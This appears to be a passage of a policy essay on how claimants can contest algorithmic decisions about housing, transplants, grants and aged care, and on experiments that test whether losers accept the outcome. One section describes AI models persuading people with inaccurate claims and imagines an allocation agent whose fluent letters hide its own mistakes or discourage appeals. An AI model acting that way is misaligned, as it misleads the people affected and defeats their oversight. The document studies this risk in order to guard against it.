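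*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contestability as an attempt to change a past one. Recourse also assumes that the claimant is cooperating with the organisation and accepts that the decision was sound. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error, and the organisation that made the decision may not want anyone to find one.

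The two purposes require different facts. Recourse has to concern something a person can change, such as gaining more work experience. "You would have got a flat if you had a different surname" is useless as advice, but it is strong evidence of discrimination. Many changes to an application could reverse the same refusal, so a council that chooses which one to mention can pick one that doesn't suggest discrimination. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves.

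A household could still miss discrimination that depends on a combination of facts. Huang and Grote give the example of a hiring model that would still reject an applicant if only their race were changed to white or only their gender to male, but not if both were changed. With ten characteristics that shouldn't affect the result, there are 1,023 combinations to change. Testing them all is practical for an auditor with a computer but not for a refused family.

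In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They set aside objections to the standards themselves, so their answer covers the first two grounds of appeal but not the third. They identify three kinds of evidence.

The simplest ground for appeal is an incorrect fact that would change the result once corrected. Ms Reed has this ground because the council recorded that her home wasn't making anyone ill, and her doctor's note shows that it was. The record must have been wrong when the council made its decision. If her daughter had become ill a month later, the refusal would still have been correct, and the illness would count in the next round.

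People can also appeal with evidence about something the system didn't take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts of the essay. This works because the school is trying to find out whether she cheated, and the drafts are relevant even if the software can't read them. A points system is less flexible. If a mother shows that a violent former partner has moved into her building, but the rules give no points for danger, an officer who follows them has to refuse her again. The council needs a published exception for serious circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and someone with the authority to apply it.

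The last kind is disagreement between equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the council could have used any of 20 versions of its agent that did equally well in testing, and 13 would refuse a particular household a flat while seven would give it one. Thirteen versions are wrong if the household should have got a flat, and seven are wrong if it shouldn't have, so a version picked at random had at least a 35% chance of getting this case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think people should be told about such disagreement in their own case.

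Their main examples are loans and cheating, where one person can succeed without anyone else losing out. But with ten flats, each of the 13 versions that refuse this household gives its place to another, whose claim may be just as uncertain. The disagreement is a good reason to review both cases, and perhaps to draw lots between them, but it doesn't show that the refused household should have got a flat.

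Odd behaviour by the agent is even weaker evidence. Suppose Ms Reed tests a few changes to her application and finds that a longer wait lowers her rank. She is right that it shouldn't, but the fault may affect only the altered application. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the usual explanation methods, even combined with correct intuitions like hers, are enough to establish only that the agent makes an error somewhere near her case.

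Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to reverse a decision, and they require only the first for a decision to be contestable. This distinction works well for scarce goods. The council can let Ms Reed start a review with a plausible account of the heater, because the review delays the couple by only a few weeks. It should ask for the doctor's note before it gives her the flat.

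### The UK's appeals panel for liver patients

The UK's National Appeals Panel for liver transplants has a ten-year record of handling appeals over a scarce good. It began work in January 2011 and considers patients who need a transplant but don't meet the criteria for joining the waiting list. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, but the centre making the appeal can't vote. An adult's appeal succeeds if at least four centres support it. The panel normally decides within five working days, but centres have 12 hours to respond if the patient may die within days.

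The panel makes exceptions under a published standard. A patient should have a better than 50% chance of surviving for five years after a transplant, with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9% risk of dying within a year without a transplant, or a poor quality of life that no other treatment can improve.

| Appeals from 2011 to 2020 | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
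| Adults in immediate danger | 56 | 52 (93%) |
| Other adults | 83 | 66 (80%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Total | 149 | 128 (86%) |

The panel declined 19 appeals, and patients or their centres withdrew the other two. Of the 19 people it turned down, 12 had cancer, often recurrent or advanced. The adults who received transplants had a median age of 39. They most often needed one because of complications from an earlier transplant or diseases of the bile ducts.

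Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 received a liver. Ten of the others became too ill while waiting, and at least two died. Among those who had a transplant, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. The national figures for adults having a planned first transplant are about 95% and 83%, so these patients did at least as well as those who met the normal criteria. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in age and illness, and it can't show whether the panel was right about the people it declined, since none of them received a liver after their appeal.

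An 86% approval rate doesn't mean that the normal criteria were usually wrong, because doctors submit the appeals, about 15 a year nationwide, and presumably choose cases they expect to win. A patient whose centre won't appeal never reaches the panel. The panel's voters work for centres whose patients compete for the same livers, which gives them a reason to be strict, but they may be more lenient if their centre wants the others' support for its own appeals later.

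The panel mostly avoids the kind of conflict that arose between Ms Reed and the couple. A successful appeal puts a patient on the list, where the usual allocation rules apply, and nobody has to give back a liver. Other patients still lose out, because 95 livers went to these patients instead, but no doctor has to tell a particular person that they missed a transplant because of an appeal. A housing council could treat households it wrongly ruled ineligible the same way, by adding them to the next round with their full waiting time.

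### When an appeal can't change the result

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that rules introduced in April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as final. A bank deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. People could appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022.

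Everyone who meets the conditions can receive the SRD grant, so a person who wins an appeal doesn't take it from anyone else, and the government could correct each mistake for R4,440 a year. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges* (Roberts, 2026) reports that lawyers for the groups challenging the rules told the court that databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time, while 99% of appeals failed. These are one side's figures. Appeals could fail this often because the first decisions were nearly always right, but if anything like a third were wrong, the appeals missed almost all of the mistakes. This would happen if the appeals checked the same faulty database again.

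In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the rules unconstitutional, including those authorising the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit with the cost of living and gradually increase the grant. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges questioned whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online, while the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). By then, someone wrongly refused the grant since the case began in July 2023 had lost more than R14,000.

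Arkansas's Medicaid programme began using a formula in 2016 to set how many hours of home care disabled people received each week. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now they entered answers to a questionnaire, and the formula put each person in a group with a set number of hours. It cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal aid lawyers sued, and the case revealed that the software mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state court stopped the state from using the formula because officials had adopted it without proper public notice.

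Dobbs could describe exactly what she needed, but she couldn't detect a fault in the software from her own result. Caputo argues that people can't meaningfully contest a government decision they can't understand or trace to anyone. As in the Arkansas case, a legal challenge may succeed because of how officials adopted a formula, without settling whether each person's hours were right.

### Australia's dispute over human override

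Australians are having a similar argument about home care for older people. According to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), an assessor enters a person's answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses a "rules-based algorithm" to set a funding level. A separate algorithm assigns one of four priorities, from urgent to standard. Funding is limited, so people receive it as it becomes available, in an order that depends on their priority and approval date (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2025). A mistake in one person's favour can therefore lengthen someone else's wait.

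The broadcaster SBS reported the case of John Wilson, who was almost 92. The tool gave him the second-highest level of funding, $58,000 a year, but a low priority, and his family learned that he would have to wait ten months. His daughter wrote to the minister that the wait was "quite possibly a lifetime". She objected only to the priority, since the funding was more than the family had expected.

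In one set of reviews reported by Aged Care Guide, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so this doesn't mean that 59% of all assessments are wrong. But the rate makes it hard to justify a rule that prevents the original assessor from changing a result that looks wrong.

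That rule was still in place in late 2026. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore human override, which the Greens welcomed as a defeat for the government in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill also needed the approval of the House of Representatives to become law. In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law still gave assessors no power to replace the system's decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman recommended such a power for results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. Yesil's *Australia Senate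 Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee called for the same change in late November.

The government plans something narrower. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of the year. It defends standardisation as a way to share limited funding consistently, which is a reasonable concern. The Senate's bill would let assessors step in when they think the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. If they often did so and the budget stayed the same, people with stricter assessors would wait longer. The department could limit this by comparing how often different assessors override the tool. A ban on overrides prevents that inconsistency,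 but leaves assessors unable to correct results they can see are wrong.

### Rights to review and explanation in the European Union

EU law gives some refused claimants a right to challenge an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and automation authorised by law. Where the exception is a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A council would more likely rely on an authorising law, which must provide its own suitable safeguards.

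Freiesleben and colleagues discuss two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that affect how far these rights reach. In one, a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court interpreted "decision" broadly, so a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a housing officer who nearly always signs the agent's list, though the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies.

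The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet and an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the agency wanted to protect trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would weigh them against her right to know. The court also suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of explanation too weak to show that a decision was wrong. They argue that the GDPR can support more, including access to the data the system used and a chance to test alternatives, but the court has not gone that far in these rulings.

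The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it can apply even when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help. It covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems in one of the Act's annexes, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

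Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not postpone the right to an explanation. A refused household could argue that the right already applies, but the council could reply that it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply. Until a court settles this or December 2027 arrives, the household would be safer relying on the GDPR and its own country's rules for challenging official decisions.

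## Testing whether losing claimants accept the decision and whether they should

After each round, the council can count how many of the thirty refused households appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded. These counts don't show whether the households that didn't appeal accepted their refusals, or whether they had good reason to. Finding out requires a planned test. The one proposed below combines methods from published experiments, and a university could run it for a group of councils.

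### What to measure

Esaiasson and colleagues measured perceived fairness by asking, "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?" and acceptance by asking, "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" Both questions used seven-point scales. The fairness question would work for the flats, but the acceptance question needs changing because a household that doesn't get a flat has no choice about complying. The council could ask how willing the household is to accept the result without trying to change it. It should also ask whether the council had the right to decide this way, since someone may leave a decision unchallenged even if they consider it illegitimate.

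The exact wording of questions about fairness and acceptance may not matter much. When Esaiasson and colleagues used different questions in their national survey, the effect of the outcome fell only from 0.416 to 0.377, and the effect of the procedure stayed close to zero. Recording what people do as well as what they say is more important, because each measure can mislead.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
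|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | Losing lowers the rating even if the procedure was good |
| Stated acceptance | A household may fear that a critical answer will hurt its next application |
| Appeals | Few appeals may mean acceptance or despair, and many may mean that the letter explained clearly how to appeal |
| Complaints | Confident writers complain more than people who struggle with forms |
| Reapplying | A household may distrust the council but have nowhere else to go |
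| Withdrawing | A household may have given up, or may have found a home |

Low numbers of appeals are especially hard to interpret. *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), a study of English homelessness law, examines why most applicants don't challenge refusals even when they still need help, and lists the barriers that stop them. JUSTICE's *Solving Housing Disputes* quotes a 2020 judgment in which the Court of Appeal described a "bleak picture" for homelessness applicants who go to court without a lawyer.

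Official counts can also miss objections. An English council has to review a homelessness decision only if the applicant asks it to. *Internal review process*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, mentions an email that gave reasons for turning down an offer of accommodation. Although the email went to a dedicated address, a court held that it wasn't a request for a review, so a count of formal reviews would have missed this objection.

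Researchers should therefore ask a random sample of the households that didn't appeal why they didn't. They should also have an independent reviewer recheck the refusals, to see whether the wrongly refused households are the ones appealing. Suppose 300 households receive letter A and 300 receive letter B. Each letter leads to 30 appeals, and the reviewer finds 15 wrong refusals in each group. If 3 of the 15 wrongly refused households appeal after letter A and 12 of the 15 appeal after letter B, then letter B is much better, even though both letters led to the same number of appeals.

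Whether people keep using a system is also hard to interpret as a sign that they accept its decisions. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022), 809 American workers played a game in which an AI system approved or refused loans. Each application cost 50 coins, a loan paid 100, and players could stop applying after the first of ten rounds. Players with higher credit scores stayed longer but didn't rate the system any fairer. They had a 70% chance of a loan and gained 20 coins per application on average, while players with a 30% chance lost 20. Some players presumably left because they were losing coins, whatever they thought of the system.

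Persuasion can also affect opinions and conduct differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. The conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the versions that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on support and on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a letter might discourage a household from appealing without improving its opinion of the council, and a survey alone wouldn't reveal this.

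### Changing one feature at random

The easiest thing to test in a live service is the refusal letter. Once the list is final, a computer can randomly assign each refused household one of two versions, such as one about its own case and one about how the system works in general. The versions should otherwise be the same, because if one is also warmer or includes a phone number, researchers can't tell which change made the difference.

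A hearing is harder to test because it can change who loses. If hearings help households with strong cases to get flats, those that lose after a hearing will have weaker cases than those that lose without one, so the two groups aren't comparable. Researchers can avoid this in a game by choosing the winners at random, as Hildreth and colleagues did in their contest with the cardboard boxes. But the hearing is then a sham, and researchers have to tell participants so afterwards.

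Losing claimants need their own analysis. Suppose a procedure raises acceptance by 0.35 points among losers and has no effect on winners. If a quarter of claimants win, the average gain across all claimants is only 0.26 points, and the council may wrongly conclude that the procedure has too little effect to be worth keeping.

Researchers should also ask onlookers, such as residents who aren't on the waiting list, to judge invented files and letters that resemble the real ones. Losing can change how people see the same conduct. In a study of how politicians respond to citizens, Esaiasson and colleagues found that people who lost on a policy were reluctant to believe that politicians had been responsive. If onlookers think a hearing was genuine and losers don't, the losers may be disappointed, or they may have noticed something that onlookers had no reason to look for. The survey should therefore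 ask losers to explain their answers.

### How many losing claimants the test needs

A reasonable target is an effect of 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, which is roughly what the good-loser message should have added to acceptance. Assume that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of losing claimants in each group is then:

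*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.35² ≈ 288*

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. If a quarter of claimants win, each group needs 384 claimants to produce 288 losers. Comparing two letters therefore requires survey answers from 576 losers. If only half of those invited answer, researchers must invite 1,152 losers.

The council refuses only thirty households every six months, so even if they all answered, it would take 20 rounds, or ten years, to reach 576 responses. If it ran the test on one round, with 15 losers in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, which is larger than most effects in the experiments on procedure. Twenty similar councils working together could finish in a single round.

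Other questions need even more people. Testing whether an effect is 0.35 points larger for losers than for winners takes about four times as many claimants, partly because there are so few winners. Detecting a fall in the appeal rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 refused households in each group.

### Imagined refusals, prizes and real flats

Vignette studies cost the least to run, and researchers can use them to study decisions too serious to experiment with, such as who gets an intensive-care bed. The ethical risks are modest, but people who have been homeless may find a story about a refusal distressing. Researchers should tell them the subject beforehand and let them stop without losing their payment.

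But people may react differently when a loss is real. The outcome mattered less in the field experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues than in their vignettes, even when both concerned the same choice between charity and a party. On a scale from 0 to 1, getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53 when students only imagined the choice, and by 0.16 to 0.26 when classes made it with real money and similar procedures. The classes' discussions may explain part of the gap, and the two vignette experiments had only 57 and 65 students. Even so, vignettes may not show how strongly a council's applicants will react.

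A paid game makes the loss real but small. Forty people could compete for ten prizes of £20, each with an invented profile that gives them a different claim. The agent ranks them and writes to the thirty losers. Each loser also receives £1, which they can keep or spend on a review by a person. If the review finds that they should have won, they receive a prize. Spending the £1 makes money on average only if the chance of success is above 5%, so the choice gives some evidence of how far they trust the result. Reaching 384 participants for one version takes about ten sessions and a little under £2,000 in prizes.

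Researchers should pay every participant in the game a fair wage, whether or not they win. They should tell participants, before they agree to take part, that some details may be misleading. If a participant loses because of a mistake the researchers planted, the researchers should pay that participant the prize.

A trial in the live service gives the most relevant evidence but has the strictest limits. Every version of the letter must be truthful and meet the council's legal duties, and every household needs the same deadline and right to appeal. An ethics committee should approve the trial. Housing officers shouldn't see anyone's survey answers, and refusing to take part must not affect an application. Researchers should never introduce a fault into a live allocation, because a family could lose a home as a result. They should test faults in vignettes and games instead, and give real applicants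 only the versions of the letter that pass.

### How a fluent agent could win acceptance for a bad decision

The main danger of using acceptance as a test is that an agent could gain it by writing well. Some studies suggest that an explanation doesn't even need content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested a food recommendation system on 30 people, who received a real explanation, an empty one or none. Trust was similar with the real and the empty explanations. This is weak evidence, because an experiment with about ten people per group could miss all but a very large difference. Henning and Langenbach's finding that the words "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings comes from a far larger sample.

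Empty explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also saw a bogus explanation, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how the AI made its prediction. Those people followed the AI less often than people who saw no explanation. Participants mostly relied on their own intuition about the songs. A refused household can't judge the decision that way, because it has never seen the other 39 applications.

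Trust may also make people check less. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to follow its advice more (correlation 0.43) and use the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations don't prove that trust caused the difference, but a reassuring letter might also make Ms Reed check less, and she would have lost her chance to appeal if she hadn't checked the facts in the letter she received.

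Language models are now very good at persuading people when asked to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults. The most effective strategy was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

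The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the chatbots' replies. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A council that kept the letters with the highest acceptance scores would be selecting in a similar way, and might end up with less accurate letters even if nobody asked the agent to mislead.

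Skilled people can't easily match these systems at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare, but AI models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length, since it averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When it had to write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

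These participants were discussing politics, and none had just lost a home, so the effects on refused households could be much smaller. But conversations with the agent call for more caution than letters, because in the 2025 experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. If the council lets refused households discuss their results with the agent, it should test those conversations separately. It should check what the agent writes as well as what households think of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for not recording how often models use manipulative tactics. In a housing case, these could include flattery or a false claim that appeals hardly ever succeed.

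### The faulty-procedure check

To test whether acceptance depends on a decision's quality, researchers need some decisions they know are bad. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) is a useful model. In its experiment, persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers, and the quiz takers earned money for being right. Because every question had a known answer, the researchers could separate helpful from harmful persuasion.

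The prize game can work the same way. The agent applies the rules correctly in half the sessions, and in the other half it records some people's two years of waiting as four months, so they miss a prize they should have won. Half the losers in each kind of session get a plain letter that lists the facts and points, and the other half get a letter in the agent's own words. The table shows invented results for acceptance on a seven-point scale. The faulty column covers only the people who lost because of the mistake, and the sound column covers people with the same profiles who lost when the agent applied the rules correctly.

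| Letter | Sound procedure | Faulty procedure | Fall in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of facts and points | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| The agent's own words | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The agent's letter should fail because most people who got it couldn't see that something had gone wrong, while people who got the plain letter could. A council that looked only at average acceptance would still choose the agent's letter.

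Before the game, researchers should set the minimum fall in acceptance that whichever letter the council plans to use must cause, for example half a point. With a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a half-point fall requires about 141 losers in each group. Showing that one letter causes a fall half a point smaller than the other requires about 282 in each of the four groups.

The game should include more than one kind of fault. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 160 people, which found that different styles of explanation may be better at exposing different problems, such as a bias throughout the model or unequal treatment in a particular case. A participant can spot a wrong date in a list of facts, but can't tell from their own letter that the agent took points off everyone in their group.

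Even a visible bias may not change how people respond to a system on average. In half of the loan games run by Gemalmaz and Yin, the AI favoured one group, approving 90% of its well-qualified applicants and only 50% of the other group's. Players saw the results for both groups after every application. Overall, they rated the biased system about as fair as the unbiased one and stayed about as long, but players in the disfavoured group rated it less fair and left earlier. The faulty-procedure check should therefore include a separate analysis of the people the fault harmed. If those people don't notice the fault either, the council can't use their acceptance as evidence that the agent is unbiased, and needs an auditor to test for bias directly.

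After participants first answer, researchers should tell them about the fault and ask again. If acceptance still doesn't fall among the people the fault harmed, they may not care about a £20 prize, or the question may be measuring resignation. Another group could get a letter with a harmless flaw, such as a spelling mistake. If that lowers acceptance as much as a lost prize does, people are reacting to how the letter is written rather than to the decision.

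Researchers should then fully debrief every participant. Esch and colleagues did this after their simulated kindergarten allocation, explaining that the AI and the other participants were fictional. In the prize game, researchers should also show participants the correct ranking and pay them what they are owed. They should contact participants again a month later, because a false impression may last. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

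### Why simulated claimants can't replace people

Researchers could use a language model to simulate refused households and find confusing questions before a trial, but the simulation can't show whether people accept losing. It would be much cheaper than studying real households. A council could generate a thousand simulated applicants in an afternoon, without an ethics committee or the risk of upsetting anyone.

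According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), large replication studies found that GPT-4, when simulating participants, reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. The faulty-procedure check tests for an interaction, namely whether a fault matters less when the agent writes the letter. Models also often produced larger effects than people did, and significant results where people had shown none. This is a serious weakness here because many of the effects of procedure on acceptance are close to zero.

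The check also depends on readers noticing a small change in meaning. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues, who slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. People changed their judgements, but the models gave nearly the same ratings. A simulated claimant might likewise miss that "two years" had been changed to "four months". The paper also warns that minor changes in prompt format can greatly alter simulated answers, so a council could try several prompts until it got the result it wanted.

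Adding detail about each household may not help. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 failed to reproduce particular people's answers to psychological questionnaires, even when given extensive information about their lives. The full title of *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) states that richer personas "fail to deliver individual fidelity".

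Much of this evidence concerns GPT-4, and current models may do better. But to show this, researchers would have to compare the models' answers with those of real people who had lost something under the same procedure, so they would still need the human trial. A simulated household also has no home to lose and no right to object, so its agreement can't give the council authority over a real household.

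### Results that should stop deployment

The council should keep the agent out of service if any result in the table below falls beyond its limit, and it should agree on the exact limits before it sees any data. The table also includes results from auditing the agent's decisions, because the faulty-procedure check covers only the faults the researchers thought to plant. It leaves out low acceptance because people can be unhappy with a sound decision, especially when it leaves them without a home.

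| Result | Why the council should stop | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| A planted fault barely lowers acceptance among the people it harmed | Their acceptance is no evidence that a decision is sound | Show claimants more of the facts and rules, then repeat the game |
| Acceptance falls less with the agent's letter than with a plain one | The agent's writing hides mistakes | Use the plain letter |
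| Acceptance stays the same after researchers reveal the fault | The survey may be measuring resignation | Change the questions or raise the stakes, then repeat the game |
| Wrongly refused households appeal less often with the new letter | The letter discourages the people who most need to appeal | Withdraw it and reopen those households' cases |
| Letters contain false claims or pressure people not to appeal | Any acceptance they produce is unearned | Correct the letters and contact everyone who received one |
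| Changing the fact cited in a letter doesn't affect the household's rank as it should | The stated reason may be false | Find the real reason and have an officer decide the case again |
| Wrong refusals fall mainly on one group | High average acceptance may conceal discrimination | Correct the agent and rerun every application |
| Repeated runs give flats to different households, and no published lottery rule covers the difference | Some households lose because of which run the council happened to use | Make the ranking stable, or draw lots openly |
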